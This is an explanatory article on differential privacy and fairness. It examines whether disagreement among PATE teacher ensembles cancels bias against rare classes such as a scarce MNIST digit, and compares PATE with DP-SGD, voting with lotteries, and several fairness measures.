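# Ensemble diversity and fairness: can a vote among disagreeing models cancel bias against minority classes?

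## What is a teacher ensemble, and what would make its decisions fair?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models that answer the same question separately, with a rule for combining their answers into one decision. Ensembles tend to make fewer mistakes than their members do alone, because the members often make different mistakes. A teacher ensemble is a design for learning from sensitive records, such as medical histories, without exposing them. Each member, or teacher, learns from its own part of the data. The teachers then vote on labels for examples used to train another model, the student, and the owner releases only the student. The best-known version is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) suggested, based on tests with digit images, that disagreement among the teachers cancels their biases against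 a rare class. Whether it does depends on what a vote can achieve and on which of two meanings of "bias" is intended.

### Classifiers and votes

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, takes a small grey image and returns a digit from 0 to 9. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels people gave to thousands of example images. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label, such as 0.6 for 8 and 0.3 for 3, and return the most likely one.

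Uniyal and colleagues started with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digit images, and made the digit 8 rare by keeping only 500 training images of it, compared with 5,000 of every other digit. A label with few training examples, like this 8, is a minority class.

Suppose 50 classifiers label a new image of an 8, and 20 output 8, 17 output 3 and 13 output 5. A majority vote requires more than half the votes, or at least 26 here, so no label wins. A plurality vote chooses the label with the most votes, so the ensemble correctly outputs 8 even though 30 of its 50 members were wrong. The two rules always agree when there are two possible labels and an odd number of members, but they often disagree when there are ten labels.

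Random selection instead uses a lottery to pick one member for each image, and the ensemble adopts that member's output. In the example, the result is 8 with probability 40%, 3 with probability 34% and 5 with probability 26%. Over many images, the accuracy of random selection is the average accuracy of the members, whereas a vote can be more or less accurate than that average. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) studies the fairness of ensembles that choose by lottery. A fairness guarantee for a lottery does not automatically hold for a vote.

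The remaining rule, averaging, uses the members' probabilities rather than only their final labels. Suppose two of three members give the image a 0.55 probability of being a 3 and 0.45 of being an 8, while the third gives it a 0.95 probability of being an 8. A vote returns 3, by two to one. Averaging returns 8, because the third member's high probability raises the average for an 8 to about 0.62. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) write in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that voting is common among simpler models and averaging among deep neural networks.

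### Shared data or separate shards

A vote among identical models gains nothing, so the members of an ensemble must differ. In the deep ensembles that Schweighofer and colleagues examine, every network trains on the same full dataset, and the networks differ because each has a random starting point and a random course through training. In a teacher ensemble, each member trains on different data. The dataset's owner splits it into shards that share no examples and trains one teacher on each.

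This difference is large for a rare class. Uniyal and colleagues used 50 teachers. If chance spreads the images evenly, each teacher receives about 100 images of every common digit but only 10 of the 8, the rare class. Each member of a deep ensemble would receive all 500 images of the 8.

Dividing the data weakens the teachers on common classes too. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), where they divided the ordinary MNIST training set among 250 teachers. The teachers averaged 83.86% accuracy, against 99.18% for one network trained on all the data. Their combined vote was right 93.18% of the time, even with privacy noise added, so voting recovered about three fifths of the lost accuracy. No digit is scarce in ordinary MNIST, however, so these averages don't show how accurate the vote would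 be on a rare one. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a later variant by Zhu and colleagues that leaves the data undivided to get better teachers.

### The PATE procedure

The data is split into shards to protect privacy. Each record is in only one shard, so it can influence only one teacher and at most one vote. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) explains that consensus protects privacy because a label on which almost all teachers agree does not depend on what any one of them has learned.

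Once the teachers are ready, the owner takes an unlabelled public image, collects a label from every teacher and counts the votes for each digit. Publishing the label with the most votes would be risky. If 8 leads 3 by a single vote, altering one record could change the result, and an observer who already knew all the other records could infer something about that one. The program therefore adds a separate random number, positive or negative, to each count. It then publishes the label with the highest noisy count and keeps the counts secret.

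In the 2016 experiment on MNIST, the random numbers had an average size of 20 votes. They had a limited effect because, with 250 teachers, the leading label beat the runner-up by over 150 votes on average, or more than 60% of the teachers. If the votes were split 20 to 17 to 13, noise of the same size would make the outcome nearly random.

The original noise followed a Laplace distribution. In 2018 Papernot and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often, and found it superior. They also let the ensemble withhold a label when no digit had a clear lead. In experiments in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025), the two kinds of noise gave nearly the same accuracy for a given degree of privacy, so the choice between them probably matters little.

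The last step is to train a student model. Every published label reveals a little information, so the ensemble can answer only a limited number of questions, and anyone who obtained a teacher could search it for traces of its training records. The owner therefore has the ensemble label a fixed number of public images, trains the student on them and keeps the teachers private. The MNIST student of Papernot and colleagues had 9,000 public images, of which the teachers labelled just 100. It used the rest without labels, through semi-supervised learning, and reached 98.00% accuracy, which made it more accurate than the vote that supplied its labels. PATE requires suitable public data, so a hospital that may not release any patient notes, to take an example from Uniyal and colleagues, cannot use it.

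### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

What the noise buys is differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much a published result may reveal about one person. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have put it to use. The standard rests on a comparison between the real computation and the same computation with one person's record left out. Whatever anyone can learn about that person from the real result should be almost the same as what they could have learned from the other. In symbols:

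Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the randomised procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually more noise.

*Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), explains ε with an example in which an insurer uses a medical study to estimate a woman's chance of dying within a year. The estimate would be 2% if the study did not include her data. If she takes part and the researchers use an ε of 0.01, it can rise to at most 2.02%. At an ε of 1 the maximum is 5.26%, and the same calculation gives about 13% at an ε of 2. The values add up across analyses of the same data, so an analysis with an ε of 0.01 followed by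 one with an ε of 0.02 has a combined ε of at most 0.03.

As a rule of thumb, the primer recommends values of ε between 1/1000 and 1, but neural networks often exceed that range. The MNIST student above had an ε of 2.04, and it was that low only because the analysis assigns a smaller privacy loss to votes with a strong consensus. A simpler calculation for the same 100 labels gives 5.80. Uniyal and colleagues tested values of 0.5, 5 and 15 on MNIST. At 15, the factor e^ε is above three million, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless.

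The main alternative to PATE is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which to shift the network's internal numbers to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, averages the results and adds random noise before taking the step. The shortening limits how much any single example can change the network, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

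DP-SGD adds noise throughout training, while PATE adds it only when the teachers' votes are counted. DP-SGD needs no public data, and it scales to larger problems than classifying digit images. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used it to train a language model with a billion parameters at an ε of at most 2, where the protected unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They judged the model comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.24, against 39.75 for a non-private Gemma model of the same size.

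### Rare labels, protected groups and two meanings of bias

The digit 8 is one of the answers the classifier can give, whereas a protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as gender or race, that need not be what the classifier predicts. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, use the example of a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The label is high or low risk, and the protected attribute is gender or ethnicity. In the digit example, left-handed writers, who write all ten digits, could stand in for such a group.

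Bias against a class and bias against a group need different remedies. A digit reader can catch more 8s by outputting 8 more readily, though it will then mislabel some 3s and 5s. That adjustment isn't possible for left-handers, because "left-handed" is not one of the outputs. Evidence about one kind of bias may also not apply to the other. Schweighofer and colleagues stress that they define groups by age, gender or race, whereas an earlier study by Ko and colleagues mostly used sets of labels as groups.

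In the fairness debate, "bias" usually means a difference between classes or groups in error rates or favourable outcomes. Statisticians use the word for systematic error, the distance between the average result of a procedure and the truth, as distinct from variance, the scatter of individual results around their average. Suppose 10% of the digits on some envelopes are 8s, and three programs estimate the share. Estimates of 4%, 5% and 6% have little variance but a bias of minus 5 points, and averaging them leaves that bias unchanged. Estimates of 2%, 10% and 18% vary a lot but have no bias, so their average is the correct 10%.

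A digit classifier that gets 97% of other digits right but only 80% of 8s has a group-level bias, whatever the cause. Its errors on 8s may be random, caused by too few training examples, or it may consistently mistake loosely drawn 8s for 3s. If 90 of 100 teachers share that tendency, the vote will almost certainly be wrong on those 8s.

*Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) connects the two meanings. When officials allot funds using noisy counts, the survey measures unfairness as the largest difference in statistical bias between any two recipients. Noise that averages out to zero can still produce such a difference. Suppose a district has one eligible child, and the noise is equally likely to be plus 3 or minus 3. The published count is then 4 or minus 2, which averages to the true count of 1. But if an official replaces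 the impossible minus 2 with 0, the average rises to 2. The same noise causes no such shift in a district with 100 children, because the published count is never negative.

### Measures of fairness

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two classes or groups. For the reader with 97% accuracy on other digits and 80% on 8s, it is 17 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any class or group, here 80%. Both are needed because small classes have little effect on overall accuracy. The test set of Uniyal and colleagues had 1,000 images of each common digit and 100 of the 8. The reader's overall accuracy on that set is 96.8%, and it would still be 95.9% if the reader misread every 8.

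Two further measures apply where one outcome is favourable, such as getting a loan or a place on a course. One is the statistical parity difference, which is the acceptance rate of the advantaged group minus that of the other group. If a program that reads handwritten application forms accepts 80 of 100 from right-handers and 60 of 100 from left-handers, the difference is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

The equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison, but only among those who deserve acceptance. Suppose 80 of the right-handers' forms were valid and the program accepted 76 of them, or 95%. Only 60 of the left-handers' forms were valid, and it accepted 57, also 95%. The equal opportunity difference is then zero, although the statistical parity difference is 0.20. If the program had accepted only 48 of the 60 valid left-handers' forms, the equal opportunity difference would be 0.95 − 0.80 =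 0.15. The right measure depends on whether the left-handers' lower rate of valid forms is itself unjust, which no formula can settle. Neither measure suits a minority class. For example, a digit reader that output 8 equally often for 8s and for other digits would satisfy statistical parity but couldn't tell 8s from other digits.

The accuracy gap between classes can also widen when accuracy improves on both. Suppose a single model correctly classifies 90% of common digits and 70% of 8s, and an ensemble raises these figures to 96% and 73%. Worst-group accuracy has improved by 3 points, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 23, because the ensemble removed 60% of the errors on common digits and only 10% of the errors on 8s. Real ensembles can also increase both accuracy and group disparities. When Schweighofer and colleagues had ten networks jointly classify faces as young or old, overall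 accuracy was 2.2 points higher than the average member's, but the statistical parity difference between men and women grew by 0.022 and the equal opportunity difference by 0.017.

A shrinking gap also doesn't prove that anyone has benefited. If accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on common digits and from 70% to 68% on 8s, the gap would narrow from 20 points to 17, but the digit reader would be worse at every digit.

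## Where does the claim that disagreeing teachers cancel bias come from?

The claim began as an explanation for an experimental result. By 2021, researchers knew that DP-SGD reduces accuracy most for classes and groups with little data, and Uniyal and colleagues tested whether PATE does the same. They found that it does, though less than DP-SGD on MNIST, and they attributed part of the difference to variety among the teachers.

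### The cost of DP-SGD to minorities

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) compared models trained with and without DP-SGD. When they trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They also trained models to judge the mood of tweets, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. All the models did almost perfectly on the Standard American tweets, but those trained with DP-SGD lost much more accuracy on the African-American tweets. Scarcity wasn't the only factor, since models with and without DP-SGD both recognised reptiles well in a set of nature photographs where reptiles were fairly rare.

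To find the cause, they used MNIST with only 500 images of the 8 and about 6,000 of every other digit. An ordinary network correctly classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With DP-SGD, at an ε of 6.23, the figures were 77% and 98%. DP-SGD shortens the gradients and adds noise. Either step alone gave 93% on the 8s, so most of the drop came from combining them.

A random batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, so the network learns them slowly and keeps making large errors on them. Large errors produce long gradients, which DP-SGD shortens the most. An 8 therefore loses most of its influence on the network, and DP-SGD adds noise about as large as what remains. In ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s began at a length of 12, against less than 3 for common digits, and all of them fell below 1 within ten passes through the data. Under DP-SGD, the gradient for the 8s, measured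 before shortening, rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes. Further training used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap between the 8s and the common digits.

Milder imbalances can cause harm too. In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect smiles in 30,000 photographs of celebrities and varied the share of men from 0.1% to 30%. With 30% men, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 percentage points, both at ε = 4.98 and at the looser ε = 16.2. With only 30 men in the dataset, the gap widened by 19 points at the looser setting and 52 at the stricter one.

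Their strictest setting, an ε of 1.15, usually produced a smaller gap than the other two. But on the dataset with 10% men, it also cut overall accuracy from 91.65% to 71.05%, in a task where guessing scores 50%. Farrand and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the noise had made the model almost random, so it treated everyone nearly alike.

### The test of PATE

Uniyal and others, including Mireshghallah, Singh and Trask, who had worked on the smile study, presented the comparison with PATE at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Besides MNIST, they used SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers labelled with the same ten digits. They kept 5,000 SVHN training images of each common digit and 2,500 of the 8, which gave each teacher about 50 images of the 8, compared with 10 on MNIST. They trained every model five times and reported the mean and standard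 deviation of its accuracy on each digit.

On MNIST, PATE's accuracy on the digit 8 was about the same at all three values of ε, from 0.5 to 15. DP-SGD's accuracy on the 8 varied a lot between runs at an ε of 0.5 and less at the higher values. At every ε, PATE's accuracy on the 8 was "almost (more than) twice" DP-SGD's.

The results on SVHN were very different. At ε values of 5 and 8, both methods averaged less than 5% accuracy on the digit 8. Random guessing would give 10%, so the models must have output 8 very rarely, even though it was still half as common as the other digits. Uniyal and colleagues count it in PATE's favour that its accuracy varied less from run to run, but an ensemble that scores below 5% in every run also has little variance, despite a large systematic error. They also list 30 students without explaining how they combined the students' results. If each reported accuracy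 is an average over 30 students, the averaging alone would make PATE look steadier.

The MNIST figures for the 8 are less precise than those for other digits because the test set has only 100 images of it. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the choice of test images gives the measured accuracy a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, compared with 3 points for a digit with 1,000 test images. Averaging five runs doesn't reduce that error if all five use the same images. The error is far too small to explain a doubling, say from 40% to 80%, but it could easily explain a difference of a few points between two values of ε, so "stable" is a loose description.

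Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* argues that private training is random enough that claiming one method is better requires a test of statistical significance. Uniyal and colleagues report standard deviations but no such test.

### Noise or diversity?

Uniyal and colleagues offered two hypotheses for the MNIST result. The first is that DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, which drowns out the gradients of the rare class, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise. The second is that the teachers pick up different patterns because they learn from different data, so combining their decisions may cancel their biases and reduce confusion about the rare class. To support the second hypothesis, they cite the theory of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which is about choosing one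 ensemble member at random, not about voting.

The experiment cannot show which hypothesis is right, because PATE differs from DP-SGD in both respects. Testing the diversity hypothesis would require a measure of how often the teachers disagree about 8s, and a comparison between the average teacher and a vote without noise. An ordinary network trained on all the data would also help, by showing how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data into shards. The paper reports none of these. Another experiment, which varied the number of teachers, did include a run with only one, but Uniyal and colleagues ran it at an ε of 5, so that teacher's vote also carried privacy noise.

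The earlier MNIST experiment included a network close to the missing one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also kept 500 images of the digit 8, and their network reached 97% accuracy on it when trained without DP-SGD. Removing DP-SGD's noise and gradient clipping recovered 20 points in a single network, which has no diversity. The noise hypothesis could therefore explain all of PATE's advantage.

Diversity may still have helped, since a teacher that has seen about ten 8s probably recognises them poorly, and the vote may have been much better than the average teacher. But then the vote made up for damage caused by splitting the data into shards, which would not show that the ensemble was fairer than one good model trained on all the data. The SVHN result also counts against a general cancelling effect, because there too 50 teachers learned from separate shards, and their vote almost never identified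 an 8.

PATE's use of public data also complicates the comparison. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) corrects for this by first training the DP-SGD model on the same public data. It compares variants of both methods that give different people different levels of privacy. On MNIST, overall accuracy was similar, at about 96% for DP-SGD and 97% for PATE. On SVHN, DP-SGD reached 74–75% and PATE 63–66%. According to the paper, SVHN is a harder task, so teachers that each see only one part of the data are less likely to be accurate. The paper gives no results for individual digits, so it doesn't show whether DP-SGD's lead extends to rare ones.

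### How much depends on tuning?

The size of PATE's advantage also depends on how well the DP-SGD model was trained. If PATE roughly doubled DP-SGD's accuracy on the 8, DP-SGD can't have scored much above 50%, even at an ε of 15. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got 77% from DP-SGD with the same number of 8s at an ε of 6.23, a stricter setting.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reports a still higher figure for a different digit. Private training at an ε of 3 reached 93% accuracy on the 5 with 500 images of it and 3,000 of each other digit. Accuracy was 97% when the 5 was as common as the other digits and 71% when only 100 images of it remained. These studies used different networks and degrees of imbalance, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but neither 77% nor 93% could double because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

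One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how much the network's internal numbers change at each training step. Uniyal and colleagues used 0.01 for DP-SGD and 0.05 for PATE and don't say how they chose these values. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that 0.05 worked best for their private network. The best rate depends on the network and the training procedure, so the lower rate is only weak evidence that the DP-SGD model in the comparison was undertrained.

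De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that tuning often removes DP-SGD's disadvantage for minorities, and that the disparity arises mainly when people reuse settings chosen for non-private training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, checked this on six datasets at an ε of 5. They tried up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length and other settings, and selected the most accurate. Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets but significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on only three. The extra disparity that DP-SGD had caused disappeared on only one dataset, which was about re-arrests.

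One of the six datasets was MNIST with about 90% of the 8s removed, nearly the same setting as in the PATE comparison. DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between 2s and 8s, and tuning did not significantly narrow it. The test used five training runs per model, so it could have missed a modest improvement. A modified form of DP-SGD scales all gradients down together instead of shortening only the long ones. After tuning, it had a significantly smaller gap on MNIST than standard DP-SGD, but it brought no consistent benefit across the other datasets.

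Part of the disagreement with de Oliveira and colleagues may come from the choice of measure. They compared how well models rank cases rather than how many they classify correctly. Demelius and colleagues found that DP-SGD can widen the gap on one of these measures without changing the gap on the other.

These results make it likely that DP-SGD harms rare digits, and that a well-tuned version harms them much less than the one PATE was compared with. The direction of the MNIST result is believable, but the factor of two is probably due more to that particular DP-SGD model than to the difference between the two methods.

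### The same contest between image generators

Some private models generate synthetic data instead of labels, so that an organisation can share it in place of the real data. Georgi Ganev compared PATE with DP-SGD for this purpose in two 2021 papers, *DP-SGD vs PATE: Which Has Less Disparate Impact on GANs?* and, with Bristena Oprisanu and Emiliano De Cristofaro, *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*.

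A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which produces artificial examples, and a discriminator, which classifies examples as real or artificial. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator classifies its output as real. In PATE-GAN, teachers trained on separate shards vote on whether each example is real. A student discriminator learns from the noisy votes, and the generator learns only from the student. The rival model, DP-WGAN, trains a single discriminator with DP-SGD.

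When Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro cut the 8s in MNIST to a tenth of their usual number, PATE-GAN kept the other digits in roughly the right proportions but produced no 8s. Removing the privacy noise made no difference. They suggest that the teachers failed to pass 8s on to the student as real. The run without noise is close to the noise-free ensemble missing from the original comparison. However, these teachers voted on whether images were real, not on which class they belonged to, so the result does not directly refute the claim about classifiers.

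PATE-GAN also increased imbalances in records about people. In Texas hospital data where the rarer sex made up less than a quarter of patients, it generated hardly any patients of that sex, except at an extremely strict ε of 0.01. The paper calls this a Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. A third model, PrivBayes, shrank the same imbalances and is the "Robin Hood" of the paper's title.

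Other results in the paper favour PATE. Classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's artificial digits missed fewer real digits than classifiers trained on DP-WGAN's, and their results varied less. The PATE-GAN classifiers even did slightly better with mild privacy noise than without it. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro think this is most likely because the teachers learn from different subsets and because noise helps the model generalise. This explanation also relies on diversity, and they did not test it separately either.

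A later audit, *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024), makes all such results harder to interpret. It examined six public versions of the program and found that every one leaked more information than its stated ε allowed. Only two versions gave the teachers separate shards. Two had no teachers, one gave every teacher the same shard because of a programming error, and one eventually showed every teacher all the data. The 2021 description of PATE-GAN does not name the version used, so its teachers may not have been diverse in the intended sense.

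The audit offers some support for PATE on a dataset of card payments in which only 0.17% of cases were in the rare class. It measured how likely a classifier trained on the synthetic data was to rank a random rare case above a random common one, where 0.5 is random guessing. The two versions with correct shards scored 0.63 and 0.74, and the other four scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro consider this consistent with the view that PATE harms minority classes less. The evidence is weak because the versions also differ in their networks and settings, and the two that scored higher leaked far more than their ε allowed.

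### The claim in later literature

No later study seems to have repeated the digit-by-digit comparison of PATE and DP-SGD classifiers. Uniyal and colleagues restated their results in a 2022 poster without new experiments. The idea has still spread. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, states that PATE generally performs well "when class imbalance can be mitigated via teacher ensembling", but does not explain when that is possible. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* presents the finding as a proposal that PATE performs better than DP-SGD at the same privacy budget, and does not mention SVHN, where neither method could recognise the digit 8.

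## What has been proved about diversity and fairness?

Uniyal and colleagues take the theory for their diversity hypothesis from a short paper by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues on replacing human decision-makers with software. Judges differ in their standards, so courts assign cases to them at random, which gives every defendant the same chance of facing each judge. A single program that decides every case removes this variety. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore consider an institution that trains several classifiers and picks one at random for each person. All their results are about this random choice, with two possible outcomes and two groups, and they leave other ways of combining classifiers to later work.

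### Lotteries among fair classifiers

Suppose a university has k admissions programs and draws program j with probability p_j for each applicant. If a_j(W) is the share of women whom program j accepts, the lottery's acceptance rate for women is

a(W) = p₁·a₁(W) + p₂·a₂(W) + … + p_k·a_k(W)

The formula for men is the same, with a_j(M) in place of a_j(W). If every program accepts women and men at equal rates, the two sums match term by term, so the lottery is fair by this measure. The proof uses linearity of expectation, which says that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however closely the parts are related. The result therefore holds no matter how often the programs agree.

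The proof also works for the true-positive rate, the share of deserving applicants a program accepts, because the set of deserving women is the same for every program. It works for accuracy on a class too, because the set of 8s is the same for every classifier.

A random draw between two programs may not preserve equal predictive value, the share of accepted applicants who deserve acceptance, because each program accepts a different set of people. Suppose one program accepts 40 men, 36 of them deserving, and 10 women, 9 of them deserving. Its predictive value is 90% for both sexes. A second program accepts 10 men, 5 of them deserving, and 40 women, 20 of them deserving, so its predictive value is 50% for both. An even draw between the two accepts 25 men and 25 women on average, but 82% of the accepted men deserve it and only 58% of the women, because most of the men come from the more accurate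 program and most of the women from the less accurate one.

The probabilities p_j must also be the same for everyone. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that receive cases one at a time and learn which members to trust. It considers equalised odds, a standard that requires both groups to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. It proves that even when every member meets this standard, no such program can always both meet it and do about as well as the best member. Suppose one member accepts everyone and another rejects everyone, so that each treats the groups alike. If the program trusts the first member early on and the second later, it will reject more of the deserving applicants from a group whose deserving applicants mostly arrive late. If fairness requires only equal overall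 error rates, running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each group solves the problem.

### Unfair classifiers that offset one another

Subtracting the women's formula from the men's shows that the lottery's gap is the weighted average of its members' signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. In one example by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the first classifier accepts 2/3 of the women and no men, and the second accepts 1/3 of the men and no women. A lottery that draws the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3 accepts 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of the women and 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of the men. An even draw would leave a gap, accepting 1/3 of the women and 1/6 of the men.

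Such a lottery can be more accurate than any single fair classifier of the same type. In another example, every classifier is a cut-off on one feature, and a high value counts in favour of a man but against a woman. Half of each sex deserves acceptance. The only cut-offs that accept both sexes at the same rate accept everyone or no one, and both are right 50% of the time. Of the two unfair cut-offs, one accepts the deserving women and no men, and the other accepts the deserving men and no women. Each is right about all of one sex and half of the other, so it is 75% accurate. An even draw between them is fair, because it accepts a quarter of each sex, and it is also 75% accurate, because a lottery's accuracy is the average of its members'. The lottery corrects no errors, but it lets the institution use two fairly accurate classifiers that it would otherwise have to reject as unfair.

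*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) reports a similar advantage for equalised odds. It describes a case in which no fixed rule can meet that standard. It also compares two classifiers of similar accuracy, a fixed one with a measured violation of 0.34 and a randomised one with a violation of 0.03.

### Equal chances or arbitrary results?

A lottery also changes how chances are spread within a group. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe two classifiers that each accept half of the men and half of the women. Both accept the same men, but each accepts exactly the women the other rejects. With an even draw between the classifiers, half of the men are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, while every woman has a 50% chance. They write that one could argue this is fairer than using either classifier alone, which would decide in advance which women succeed. Standard fairness measures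 don't capture the difference because they compare only group averages.

The drawback is that a woman's result then depends on luck. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, showed that luck can play a large role even without a deliberate lottery. They trained a model of student performance several times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. The models mostly agreed about each student. But after they adjusted each model to make it fairer to groups, the predictions were consistent for only about half of the students, and for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. The models had similar accuracy and group fairness, so neither measure revealed the inconsistency.

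They also proved that 11 models can give every person in a dataset conflicting predictions, even if each model is wrong about at most 10% of people and has exactly equal accuracy across groups. This can happen because the models can make their mistakes on different people.

Long and colleagues consider an organisation that keeps one such model and applies it to everyone, whereas the lottery makes a new draw for each person. In both cases, however, applicants who do not differ in any relevant way can get different decisions by chance. Long and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many models, and they proved that the probability that two such averages differ noticeably falls exponentially as the number of models grows. It took 30 adjusted models to reduce the scatter to the level of the unadjusted ones on one dataset, and 17 on another. They observed that the averages remained fairly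 even-handed between groups, but did not prove it.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend randomization in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting each person's claim to a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. If one patient's claim is slightly stronger, that patient should have better odds, but the other should still have a chance.

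Jain and colleagues' second argument is about repeated decisions. If ten employers use the same screening model, all ten will turn down any applicant it wrongly rejects. If each employer independently gave that applicant a 50% chance of being hired, the probability of ten rejections would be just under 0.1%. They note that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring.

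These arguments are strong when several people deserve something that only some of them can have. They don't apply to reading a digit or diagnosing an illness, because a correct answer for one patient takes nothing from another. They may also fail to persuade the public. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked laypeople what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. Of six options, a random outcome was the least popular, and respondents preferred to leave the decision to a human expert.

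### Teachers with the same expected bias

In the lottery examples, gaps cancel because the classifiers lean in opposite directions. PATE gives no reason to expect this of its teachers. If the owner deals out the records at random and trains every teacher in the same way, each one has the same expected accuracy on common digits and the same expected accuracy on 8s. Let Δ be the difference between the two. By linearity, the expected gap of a random draw from k teachers is

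(1/k) · (Δ + Δ + … + Δ) = Δ

Adding teachers averages out the variance but leaves the bias, so the expected accuracy gap does not change. Suppose the teachers average 90% on common digits and 50% on 8s. One teacher may have a gap of 30 points and another a gap of 50, and they may misread different 8s, but a teacher drawn at random still has an expected gap of 40 points.

Opposite gaps are more likely when the shards come from different sources, such as one hospital that treats mostly women and another that treats mostly men. Even then, the gaps cancel only if they happen to balance. With random shards, the theory of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore predicts no cancelling. If PATE reduces the gap, the reduction has to come from the vote.

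### From a lottery to a vote

An institution could run the same lottery by collecting every member's vote and accepting each applicant with a probability equal to the share of votes in favour. An applicant with 40% of the votes would have a 40% chance. A majority vote would always reject that applicant and always accept one with 60%, so a group's acceptance rate would depend on how the votes are spread across its applicants, not only on its average share of votes.

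In a simple example, three classifiers screen two groups of three applicants, A and B. Every classifier accepts one applicant from each group, so each is perfectly fair by acceptance rate. All three accept A1 in group A, but in group B the first accepts B1, the second B2 and the third B3.

| Applicants | Votes in favour | Chance in a lottery | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | Accept |
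| A2 and A3 | 0 of 3 | 0% | Reject |
| B1, B2 and B3 | 1 of 3 each | 33% each | Reject |

The lottery accepts a third of each group on average, but the majority vote accepts a third of group A and nobody in group B. If all six applicants deserve acceptance, the vote also violates equal opportunity, although every classifier satisfies it. The classifiers disagree about everyone in group B, as they did about the women in the earlier example, so the lottery gives these applicants equal chances while the vote rejects them all.

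Disagreement can also help a group. Suppose each of three classifiers accepts two of the three applicants in each group. They all reject A3 in group A, but each rejects a different person in group B. Everyone in group B then gets two of the three votes, so the majority vote accepts all of group B but only two thirds of group A.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) analyses whether a system built from fair parts is itself fair, a problem that includes voting. It mainly uses an individual standard of fairness, under which similarly qualified people must have similar chances. It proves that even if each college meets this standard, the colleges together can be unfair when judged by applicants' chances of getting into at least one.

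Their example with two groups shows why. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of an offer from each college. In the second group, half have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, which also averages 75%. After two independent applications, 93.75% of the first group have at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of the second. The second group gains less because another application doesn't help the half who were already certain of an offer.

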